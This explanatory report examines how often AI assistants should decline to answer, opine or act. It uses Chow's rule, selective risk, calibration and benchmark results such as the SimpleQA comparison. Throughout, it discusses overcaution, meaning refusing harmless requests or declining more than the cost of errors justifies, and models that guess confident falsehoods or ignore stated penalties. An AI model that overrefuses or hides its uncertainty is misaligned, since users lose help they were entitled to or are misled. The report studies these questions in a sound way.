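# How often a well-aligned assistant should decline to answer, opine or act

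## What it means for an assistant to decline

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. An assistant declines when it does not give an answer or opinion, or take an action, that someone requested. Declining takes four forms, which have little in common apart from this outcome.

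An assistant abstains when it declines a question because its answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open-source model that was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher who is not famous. The model gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Replying "I don't know" would have been an abstention.

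A user asks for a tutorial on picking a front door lock. If the assistant declines because it judges the tutorial harmful, or because its developer forbids such help, that is a refusal.

A user asks whether the voting age should be lowered to sixteen. The assistant sets out the main arguments and takes no side. It declines to give an opinion on a contested matter but is still willing to inform the user.

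A user tells an assistant with access to a computer to clear out old files, which include a folder of tax records with no backup. The assistant defers if it stops and asks the user before deleting anything.

### Why one rate is not enough

Overcaution is declining when answering or acting would have been better, and overactivity is the reverse. The consequences of these mistakes, and the ways people could detect them, depend on the kind of declining.

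| Kind | Reason to decline | Cost of overcaution | Cost of overactivity | Evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The answer is probably wrong, or none exists | The user misses a correct answer | The user believes something false | The facts, once the assistant has to answer anyway |
| Refusal | Harm, or a rule against it | A user with a harmless request gets no help | The assistant contributes to harm | A judgement about how harmful the request was |
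| Withholding an opinion | The matter is contested | The user gets no verdict on something that has one | A great many users hear the same side | A judgement about whether the matter is contested |
| Deferral | The action is risky, or the user's intent unclear | Interruptions and delay | Lost files, misspent money | Whether the user would have approved |

Abstention is the easiest of these to check, since a factual question, such as someone's date of birth, has one right answer. Refusals are harder to check because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, class the lock-picking tutorial as a harmful instruction that a model must refuse. An apprentice locksmith would class it differently, as would many people who have been locked out of their homes. Any error rate for refusals therefore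 depends on who labelled the requests.

Pooling the four kinds into one rate hides most of this. Suppose an assistant's overall decline rate falls from 12% to 8% after an update. The same drop could come from the assistant refusing fewer harmless requests or from it making up facts, such as birthdays, that it used to say it didn't know.

If all declining came from a single disposition inside the model, a single rate would capture it well enough, and some evidence supports a shared disposition. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts, each set on one topic and in one format: a question beyond the model's knowledge, an unsafe request, and, for each of these, a matching prompt that the model should answer. They took the difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts in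 each pair, then averaged over all the sets to get one direction in the activations for "don't know" and one for "unsafe". At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Itai and colleagues, working mainly with one small model, found that pushing its activations along the direction for one kind of declining also changed how often it declined for other reasons.

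But refusing unsafe requests and admitting ignorance overlap only partly, and more in one direction than the other. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to tell unsafe requests from safe ones also told unknowable questions from answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable questions was only 58 to 63% accurate at identifying unsafe requests, where guessing would give 50%. The overlap is also a reason to count the two kinds of declining separately. When Son and colleagues trained models first on safety and then on admitting ignorance, the models refused unsafe requests at a high rate but lost a substantial part of their general ability and factual accuracy. The opposite order preserved both. A developer who tracked only the combined decline rate could easily mistake this damage for caution.

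These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six of their models behaved as intended, which removes the borderline cases. Neither team looked at opinions or actions.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

The decline rate is the share of requests that an assistant declines, and coverage is the remaining share, which it fulfils. The term "coverage" comes from selective classification, a branch of machine learning in which a classifier may give no answer when its confidence is low. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the framework to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and gives the example of a bank that scores loan applications by machine. A wrong score can cost the bank enough that it may prefer no score.

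Selective risk is the error rate among the requests the assistant chose to answer. Write g(x) = 1 if the assistant answers request x and 0 if it declines, and let e(x) = 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, averaging over requests,

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[e(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Declining is meant to lower this risk, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that lets the user of an image classifier set the tolerable risk in advance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee an error of 2% with probability 99.9%, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five. Coverage was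 almost 60%, so the classifier declined to label just over 40% of the images. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Neither number means much alone. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, compares a model with 85% accuracy that abstains on 5% of questions with another that has the same accuracy and abstains on 40%. Accuracy here has to mean accuracy on the questions attempted, and an accuracy figure alone would not distinguish the two models. The reverse also happens, as with these two invented assistants, each facing 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones:

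| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 700 | 620 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 80 | 100 |
| Answerable, declined | 120 | 180 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 40 | 100 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 60 | 0 |
| Decline rate | 18% | 18% |
| Selective risk | 14.6% | 24.4% |

Assistant B declines exactly as often as A and never once in the right place.

The five counts follow *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on declining. Researchers often report "abstention recall", the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, but they differ on which cases call for it. Itai and colleagues count only the unanswerable questions, which gives Assistant A 60 out of 100, or 60%. The survey's formula also counts answerable questions that the model got wrong, on the view that it should have abstained from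 those too, which gives 60 out of 180, or 33%. This second formula relies on hindsight. An assistant that is justifiably 90% sure of its answers will still get one in ten wrong, and answering those questions was usually sensible.

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers turn out right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not, and overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Calibration can therefore be good at some levels of confidence and poor at others. For an assistant, it matters most around the level at which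 it switches from answering to declining.

Good calibration also isn't enough to tell an assistant which questions to decline. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Ravikumar makes the same point about models. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident is well calibrated, while one that is right 70% of the time and always 95% confident is more accurate but overconfident. Because the first model is equally confident about every question, it can't use its confidence to choose which ones to skip.

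Caution also does not imply miscalibration. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20% does not necessarily think rain is likely; they may just hate getting wet. Likewise, an assistant can judge its own reliability accurately and still decline often because its developer considers errors serious.

### Two schemes from the literature

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for declining in general and group the reasons for it under the query, model knowledge and human values. A query may be incomplete, such as "What causes the symptoms?" with no symptoms specified, or unanswerable, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Model knowledge covers questions that have an answer the model may lack, such as the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director too obscure for some models. Human values covers requests that endanger safety, privacy or fairness,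 and requests for the assistant's own opinions or values.

The scheme gives each heading a score between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the query and reply align with human values. If any score is 0, the system declines outright, and if all are 1, it answers. In between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, for example with a weighted average or a set of cut-offs. Only the second score measures confidence in the ordinary sense. Wen and colleagues note that answerability and values are hard to express as model confidence, which limits how much an assistant's calibration can explain about when it declines.

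The query and model knowledge headings together cover abstention. The human values heading covers both refusal and withholding an opinion, which fit together awkwardly because a question about the voting age endangers nobody. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, instead groups subjective questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details, and mostly leaves out policy refusals. The voting age is therefore a matter of values in one scheme and of uncertainty in the other, which is a fair reason to count opinions separately. Neither scheme has a heading for deferral, because both concern replies in words, and the closest category is the ambiguous query.

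Ravikumar separates four things that researchers call abstention:

- Epistemic abstention happens when calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and it matches abstention as defined above.
- Prescriptive or safety refusal happens when a policy rules out the natural reply. This is refusal, and it would also take in an opinion that the developer tells the assistant to keep to itself.
- A partial or contextual answer gives what information there is when a full commitment would be unwarranted. It can accompany any of the four kinds of declining.
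- The recursion-theoretic "I don't know" comes from a theorem by Alexander Bastounis and colleagues. They proved that a system which reasons consistently across rewordings of a problem, and always answers, must go wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem. The way out is a function that computes when to give up. It is a mathematical object, and it has no rate that anyone could measure.

Ravikumar wants benchmarks to score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to report abstention rates and calibration alongside accuracy. He also wants them to identify the classes of problem where abstaining is the right response. The scoring covers only epistemic abstention, since including safety refusals would confound a model's knowledge with its policy. Deferral is again missing because he leaves multi-step and interactive work as an open problem.

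### Replies that are partly declines

Real replies are often harder to sort. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Suppose the assistant tells the owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by five, and asks what the dog weighs. Their definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, so it covers this reply, though the owner would probably call it help.

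*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) counts hedged replies and outright abstentions in one rate, whereas Ravikumar counts only clean abstentions, so the same transcripts can produce quite different decline rates. Wen and colleagues describe a better practice from earlier work, which sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. An auditor can then report the decline rate with and without partial refusals. A hedged reply may also be a good answer that states its confidence. Auditors should check an answer such as "probably 1912" for calibration, together with the other answers marked "probably".

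Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to decide which replies were abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. A gap of a few percentage points between two assistants may therefore come from classification errors.

An assistant that asks a clarifying question declines the request for the moment but may fulfil it a minute later, so the question counts as a decline per message but often not per conversation. Wen and colleagues argue that declining should generally work this way, as a step toward getting the missing information. A clarifying question doesn't necessarily mean the assistant doubts its ability to do the task. An assistant that asks which folder to delete may be sure it can delete the folder. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, recommends clarifying questions to avoid mistakes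 about what the user wants. For mistakes in carrying out the request, it recommends, among other things, expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects.

Some refusals come from other parts of the system, not the main model. Wen and colleagues describe systems that screen the request before the model sees it, and others in which a second model inspects the finished reply and can block it. Users and logs see these blocks as refusals, but they have nothing to do with the main model's confidence. An audit that cannot separate them from the model's own refusals measures the product as a whole. That may be what a buyer wants, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the model is.

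### From calibration to an expected rate

Suppose an assistant is calibrated and declines whenever its chance of being right falls below some threshold. How its confidence is spread over the questions it receives then determines how often it declines. If its chance of being right is below the threshold on 15% of questions, it should decline 15% of them. If an auditor expects that rate but observes 30%, can the auditor conclude that the assistant is miscalibrated?

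Miscalibration would explain the gap, but so would a stricter threshold set by the developer or a month in which users asked harder questions. Weather forecasters also have to account for case mix, which for an assistant means the proportions of easy, hard, harmless and risky requests. *Forecast verification*, a reference guide for meteorologists, warns that forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather was easier to forecast. An unexpected rate is evidence of miscalibration only to the extent that the auditor can rule out these other explanations. Refusals, opinions and actions add a further difficulty, because the relevant confidence is about whether a request is harmful, a question is contested, or the user would approve, rather than whether an answer is true.

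## Working out the right rate from confidence and the cost of errors

How sure an assistant should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Engineers faced the same choice when they built machines to read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that could reject a badly printed character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome and worked out which characters the machine should reject to minimize the expected penalty. Later writers call the result Chow's rule. Once someone has set the penalties, the rule gives the right decline rate for any assistant that knows its own chance of being right.

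### Chow's rule

Let a right answer score 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and declining score 0. The penalty L is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Declining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p − L(1 − p) is above 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the assistant should answer only if

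p > L / (1 + L) = t

If p equals t, answering and declining have the same expected score. The penalty that gives a threshold of t is L = t / (1 − t). A penalty of 1 means a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 means 75%, and a penalty of 9 means 90%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, because a wrong guess loses no points.

The total score is the sum of the scores on each question, so making the better choice on every question gives the best total. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, uses this argument to prove a more general result, that it is best to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining. Nobody has to choose a decline rate, because it is simply the share of questions on which confidence falls below t.

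Researchers write the same rule on different scales. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the machine rejects when its chance of being right is below 1 − c. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. They find this easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change which choice is best, so the versions give the same rule when c = 1 − t.

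All of them treat the penalty for declining as fixed and known. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth B, an error carries a penalty of C and declining carries a penalty of D, perhaps because the user has to look elsewhere. The confidence threshold for answering becomes (C − D) / (B + C). A larger D lowers the threshold, and if D equals C the assistant should always answer.

The right rate also depends on the number of possible answers. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply Chow's rule to physicists who discard some of their measurements. They find that when there are only two possible answers and a right one carries no penalty, one should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error. The more likely of two answers is right at least half the time, so guessing it has a lower expected penalty than declining.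 By the same reasoning, an assistant taking a true/false test with a penalty of 1 for errors never gains by declining, however little it knows, so answering every question is not a sign of recklessness.

The assistant can follow the rule without an exact probability, as long as it knows which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which means a threshold of 80%. The decision is then the same whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%.

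### The rate for a thousand questions

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and knows its chance of being right on each.

| Questions | Chance of being right | Expected errors if it answers them all |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 8 |
| 200 | 85% | 30 |
| 150 | 70% | 45 |
| 150 | 40% | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 |

At a threshold of 50%, the assistant should decline the last two groups, which contain 250 questions, or 25% of the total. The next table gives the right rate at four thresholds and the total score each policy would earn if the true penalty were 1, 3 or 9.

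| Threshold t | Penalty L | Decline rate | Right answers | Errors | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 | Score if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 737 | 263 | 474 | −52 | −1,630 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 667 | 83 | 584 | 418 | −80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40% | 562 | 38 | 524 | 448 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60% | 392 | 8 | 384 | 368 | 320 |

In each score column, the policy with the matching threshold scores highest. The assistant has the same knowledge and is perfectly calibrated in every row, yet the right decline rate ranges from 0% to 60%.

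The right rate also changes if the mix of questions changes, even when the penalty stays the same. Suppose the five groups contain 600, 200, 100, 70 and 30 questions in an easier month, and 200, 200, 150, 250 and 200 in a harder month, with the same chance of being right within each group as before.

| Threshold t | Easier month | Original month | Harder month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 45% |
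| 0.75 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 60% | 80% |

At a threshold of 50%, the assistant declines more than four times as often in the harder month as in the easier one, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

The right rate depends on how confidence varies across questions, so average accuracy is not enough to work it out. The assistant in the example would get 73.7% of the questions right if it answered all of them. Another assistant might have a 73.7% chance of being right on every question. That second assistant should decline nothing at a threshold of 50% and everything at 75%.

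Accuracy does limit how often an assistant should decline, though. Every question that a calibrated assistant declines at a confidence threshold t has an error probability of at least 1 − t. If it declines a share R of the questions, its error rate when forced to answer all of them must therefore be at least (1 − t) × R. Hellman and Raviv (1970) state this inequality in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and it provides a quick check on an observed rate. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of questions wrong when forced to answer them all. With a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, it should never decline more than 10% / 0.5 = 20%. If it declines 30%, it is overcautious for that penalty, however its confidence is spread. The check becomes less useful as the threshold rises. For the assistant in the section's earlier example, the ceiling is 53% at a threshold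 of 50% and above 100% at a threshold of 75%.

### Predicting the errors from the declines

An assistant's decline rates at different thresholds contain much more information than any one of them. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that they determine the error rate. Let R(s) be the share of questions whose error probability exceeds s, and let u = 1 − t, so that R(u) is the decline rate at threshold t. Then

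error rate = (integral of R(s) from 0 to u) − u × R(u)

The error rate here is the number of errors divided by all the questions, including the declined ones.

To see why this holds, take the smaller of e and u for each question, where e is the question's error probability. This is e if the assistant answers and u if it declines, so its average over all questions is the error rate plus u × R(u). The average is also the area under R(s) between 0 and u, because each question adds to R(s) at every s below its own e, and so adds a strip whose length is the smaller of e and u. Setting the two expressions equal and subtracting u × R(u) gives the formula.

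In the example at t = 0.5, u is also 0.5. All of the questions have an error probability above s until s reaches 0.02, 60% of them do from there to 0.15, 40% from there to 0.30, and 25% from there to 0.50. The area is

0.02 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.208

Subtracting u × R(u) = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 leaves 0.083, or 83 errors in 1,000 questions, which matches the table.

The decline curve, which plots the decline rate against the threshold, can therefore be used to test calibration. An auditor can give the assistant the same questions under many different penalties and count how often it declines under each. The auditor can then use the formula to predict how many errors the assistant should make if the confidence implied by its declining is accurate, and needs an answer key only to check that prediction. Suppose the prediction at t = 0.5 is 83 errors and the assistant makes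 150. If its mistakes are independent, a calibrated assistant would make between 67 and 99 errors in about 19 runs out of 20, so chance is a poor explanation and the assistant is overconfident. Its declining implied that it would get 89% of the 750 answered questions right, but it got 80%. A count well below 83 would mean that it was underconfident about the questions it answered.

The test needs closely spaced thresholds. If the auditor tries only 50%, 75% and 90%, the declines give only a rough measure of the assistant's confidence on each question. The 200 questions that the assistant answers at 75% and declines at 90% could each have an error probability anywhere from 10% to 25%. Adding up such ranges in the example gives anything from 58 to 165 errors at t = 0.5, so 150 errors would prove nothing. With a threshold every five percentage points, the range shrinks to between 75 and 113,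 and 150 is clearly too many.

A rougher version needs only two thresholds. Combes and Ferrie explain that the slope of the trade-off between errors and declines equals the cost of declining, which is u in this report's notation. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should therefore prevent between 0.25 and 0.5 errors per additional decline, on average. In the example, 150 additional declines prevent 45 errors, or 0.30 each. If an assistant declined 150 more questions and avoided only 15 errors, most of those declines would have been a mistake. The slope falls as the threshold rises, so caution has diminishing returns. In the example, the first 100 declines prevent 90 errors, while the 200 added between thresholds of 75% and 90% prevent only 30.

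All of this assumes that the assistant responds to the stated penalty. Many models barely do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that earlier work, RiskEval, found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty. So when predicted and actual errors differ, the model may be misjudging its own accuracy, or it may be judging it well but not applying the threshold. In both cases, how often it declines is a poor guide to how often it is right.

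Poor calibration also undermines the case for a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose an assistant's stated confidence is accurate for geography, but when it claims 90% confidence about a drug dose, it is right only 75% of the time. To have it answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, the developer would have to require a stated confidence of 75% for geography and 90% for doses. Correcting the stated confidence would be better, but a developer who can't do that can still adjust the thresholds.

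### Which questions the assistant declines

Suppose two assistants face the original 1,000 questions and each decline 250. The first declines the 250 it is least likely to get right and makes 83 errors in 750 answers, a selective risk of 11.1%. The second declines 250 at random and makes about 197 errors, a selective risk of 26.3%, the same as if it had answered everything. With a penalty of 1, the second assistant scores about 356, compared with 474 for answering everything.

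A risk-coverage curve shows this difference. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener plot risk against coverage and ask which combinations a classifier can achieve. One can draw the curve for an assistant by ranking the questions by confidence, declining more of them at each step, starting with the lowest-ranked, and recording the selective risk each time.

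| Coverage | Selective risk, weakest questions declined first | Selective risk, questions declined at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 90% | 19.2% | 26.3% |
| 75% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 26.3% |

The error rate at a given decline rate depends on how confidence is measured. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked one ImageNet classifier's predictions by two different confidence scores. The simpler score was the classifier's highest output for any label. The other measured how much the outputs varied when the classifier was run many times with random parts switched off. When the classifier declined the 40% of predictions ranked least confident, its top choice was wrong on 10% of the rest with the simpler score and on more than 20% with the other.

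Geifman and El-Yaniv also measured how much coverage fell as they lowered the guaranteed error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, lowering the rate from 6% to 5% reduced coverage by about 2 percentage points. Lowering it from 2% to 1% reduced coverage by about 6 points, to 79%.

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, so it cannot reveal miscalibration. Suppose the assistant in the example put its chances of being right in the five groups at 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%. The curve would not change, because the order is the same. But at a threshold of 50% this assistant would decline nothing and make 263 errors, when its confidence scores imply 99. Checking the errors against Chow's formula would reveal the miscalibration. An auditor needs both the curve and the formula, because a different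 threshold can compensate for bad calibration if the curve is good, but no threshold will help if the curve is flat.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested how much a language model benefits from better ranking of its answers. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and kept its answers fixed while comparing two filters. One filter prompted the model to judge whether each answer was true and converted its response into a calibrated probability. The other used a copy of the model trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each filter released an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the trained filter raised the average share of answers released from 20.2% to 30.9% over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Changing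 the threshold could not have achieved both gains with the first filter's ranking.

The improvement did not carry over fully to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The trained filter still did better than the other one, but it scored below a system that declined every question. Terven and colleagues give a formula that explains how this can happen. If a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average score is

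coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

The score is positive only if the accuracy of the released answers exceeds the threshold. Both filters were calibrated on TriviaQA and used on NQ-Open without adjustment, and probabilities that are right for one set of questions can easily be wrong for another.

### Fixing the error rate or the coverage instead

Some developers can't say what an error costs but know what error rate they can accept, or how many declined requests their staff can handle. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways to set the problem up: put a cost on declining, maximise coverage while keeping selective risk under a limit, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a limit. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, declining when the chance of error is above some threshold. The three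 differ in how one finds the threshold. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the third version, although Chow's 1957 abstract mentions minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

Meeting a target error rate can require some randomness. Suppose the developer wants a selective risk of 5% on the original 1,000 questions. Answering only the 98% group gives a risk of 2%, and adding the whole 85% group raises it to 6.3%. The assistant can answer at most the 98% group and 120 of the 200 questions in the 85% group, which gives 26 errors in 520 answers. It has no basis for choosing which 120 to answer, so under Franc and colleagues' strategy it chooses at random, answering each of the 200 with a probability of 60%.

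With a 5% target error rate, a general assistant can answer 90% of the questions in the 85% group in the easier month but only 30% in the harder month, because easy questions lower the average error rate and make room for riskier answers. Whether someone gets an answer to a question about their tax return therefore depends on what everyone else asked that month, even though a mistake would harm them just as much. A target error rate suits a stream of similar requests for which someone has promised an overall level of accuracy, such as reading dates off scanned invoices, much better than it suits a public assistant that handles mixed requests.

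The target may also be out of reach. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, in some settings, a learner that must guarantee zero errors has to reject everything. In the example, even a 1% target would make the assistant decline all 1,000 questions, because its best group has a 2% error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that guarantees such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's, which are estimated from data, cover only a single target chosen in advance. A developer who tries ten targets and keeps the one with the best results can't claim the same guarantee for it.

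Fixed coverage makes sense when declined requests go to a limited number of people. A support team that can take 250 questions a day out of 1,000 needs an assistant that declines 25%. But the error rate then changes with the questions. In the harder month, an assistant with fixed coverage of 75% has to answer 200 of the questions it has only a 40% chance of getting right, and its selective risk rises from 11% to 27%. In the easier month, it declines 50 questions it has an 85% chance of getting right, just to fill the quota.

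Setting a cost per error avoids both problems because the assistant's response to a question then depends only on that question. It is therefore the best default for an assistant that serves many people, provided someone can specify the cost.

### When nobody knows the cost

Often nobody can. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may not even have the same units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine putting a price on an autopilot that hands back control. For a language model, Kalai and colleagues call the value of a response context-specific and subjective. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They add that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every penalty greater than zero fits that ranking. In the example, such penalties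 can justify any of these rates:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Right decline rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Below 10% | 0% |
| 0.11 to 0.67 | 10% to 40% | 10% |
| 0.67 to 2.33 | 40% to 70% | 25% |
| 2.33 to 5.67 | 70% to 85% | 40% |
| 5.67 to 49 | 85% to 98% | 60% |
| Above 49 | Above 98% | 100% |

Existing scoring schemes give some idea of which penalties people find reasonable. *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, an explainer from the United Nations University, mentions that older versions of the SAT, the American college admissions test, penalised wrong answers. They took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. The same explainer quotes a sample instruction for language models with a penalty of 3, and Kalai and colleagues discuss a score with a penalty of 1. As the penalty rises from a quarter of a point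 to 3, the right rate in the example rises from 10% to 40%. A penalty of 9, which is hardly extreme for medical or legal questions, raises it to 60%.

The objection is right that no single decline rate is correct for everyone, but some rates are still better than others. Someone who believes an error is between one and two times as bad as a right answer is good doesn't need a more exact figure, because the right rate in the example is 25% throughout that range. With real questions, confidence is spread more evenly, so the right rate would shift more gradually as L changes, but a rough idea of L still rules out most rates.

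Moderate mistakes about L also lower the score fairly little. If the true penalty is 3, the score falls from 448 to 418 when the developer assumes 1, and to 368 when the developer assumes 9. Larger mistakes do more damage, especially when the developer underestimates the harm. If the true penalty is 9 and the developer assumes 1, the score falls from 320 to −80, so users would have been better off with an assistant that never answered.

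The problem is harder when users face different penalties for a wrong answer. Suppose half face a penalty of 1 and half a penalty of 9, and both groups ask the same mix of questions. An assistant that can't tell them apart should use the average penalty, 5, which gives a confidence threshold of 83% and a decline rate of 40%. (Averaging the two thresholds would give 70%, which is too low.) Its average score is 372 per 1,000 questions. An assistant that can tell them apart would decline 25% of questions from the first group and 60% from the second, and average 452. Learning the stakes, by asking the user or reading them from the context, is therefore worth 80 points per 1,000 questions. The assistant could instead give each answer with a calibrated probability so that users can apply their own thresholds, but this works only for users who take the number into account.

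Costs also vary between questions from the same user. *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures the usefulness of language models when errors have different costs, notes that an existing generalised measure of selective risk leaves open how to estimate the cost of each error. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and declining scores 0. If an assistant is 95% sure of a lift's weight limit and the penalty for a mistake is 50, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.55, so it should decline. If it is only 40% sure what an acronym in a chat message means but the penalty is 0.5, answering has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10, so it should answer even though it will probably be wrong. An auditor who had no cost estimates and ranked the two questions by confidence alone would count both decisions as mistakes.

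## Measuring how often models decline factual questions

Most tests of factual knowledge report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, so a wrong answer counts the same as "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0%, and a model gets its best score by answering everything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while declining scores zero. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that always declines.

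OpenAI published a comparison in 2025 that shows the effect in two of its models, both now superseded. The comparison used SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one right answer.

| | GPT-5-mini (with thinking) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, the older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. Per 100 questions, it answered 51 more than GPT-5-mini did, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. The next table scores both models at several penalties, in points per 100 questions, including the quarter-point penalty the old SAT used.

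| Penalty L | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Someone would have to think a wrong answer less than a twentieth as bad as a right answer is good to prefer o4-mini.

GPT-5-mini declined 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, which was hard for it, but it still answered too often at a penalty of 1. The threshold for answering at that penalty is 50%, and the model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. Judging whether a decline rate is too high or too low therefore also requires the shares of questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

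OpenAI's article argues that adding a few tests for hallucination (confident false statements) will not change much while hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing, so the main tests themselves need new scoring. The argument is based on incentives, and the article reports no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and ended up with a different model. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers is easier to justify, since readers can then apply whatever penalty for wrong answers they like.

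The article also points out that a model can recognize its limits without having much knowledge. A small model that can't understand Māori can correctly decline every question in Māori, while one that understands some has to judge its confidence on each question, which is harder. So there is no reason to expect decline rates to fall smoothly as models improve, or the weakest models to guess most often when they should decline.

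### Telling models the penalty

If accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing, one remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues tried this in a 2026 *Nature* article with an open-rubric test, whose instructions state how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention earn. They gave 4,326 questions to four leading models of the time, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%.

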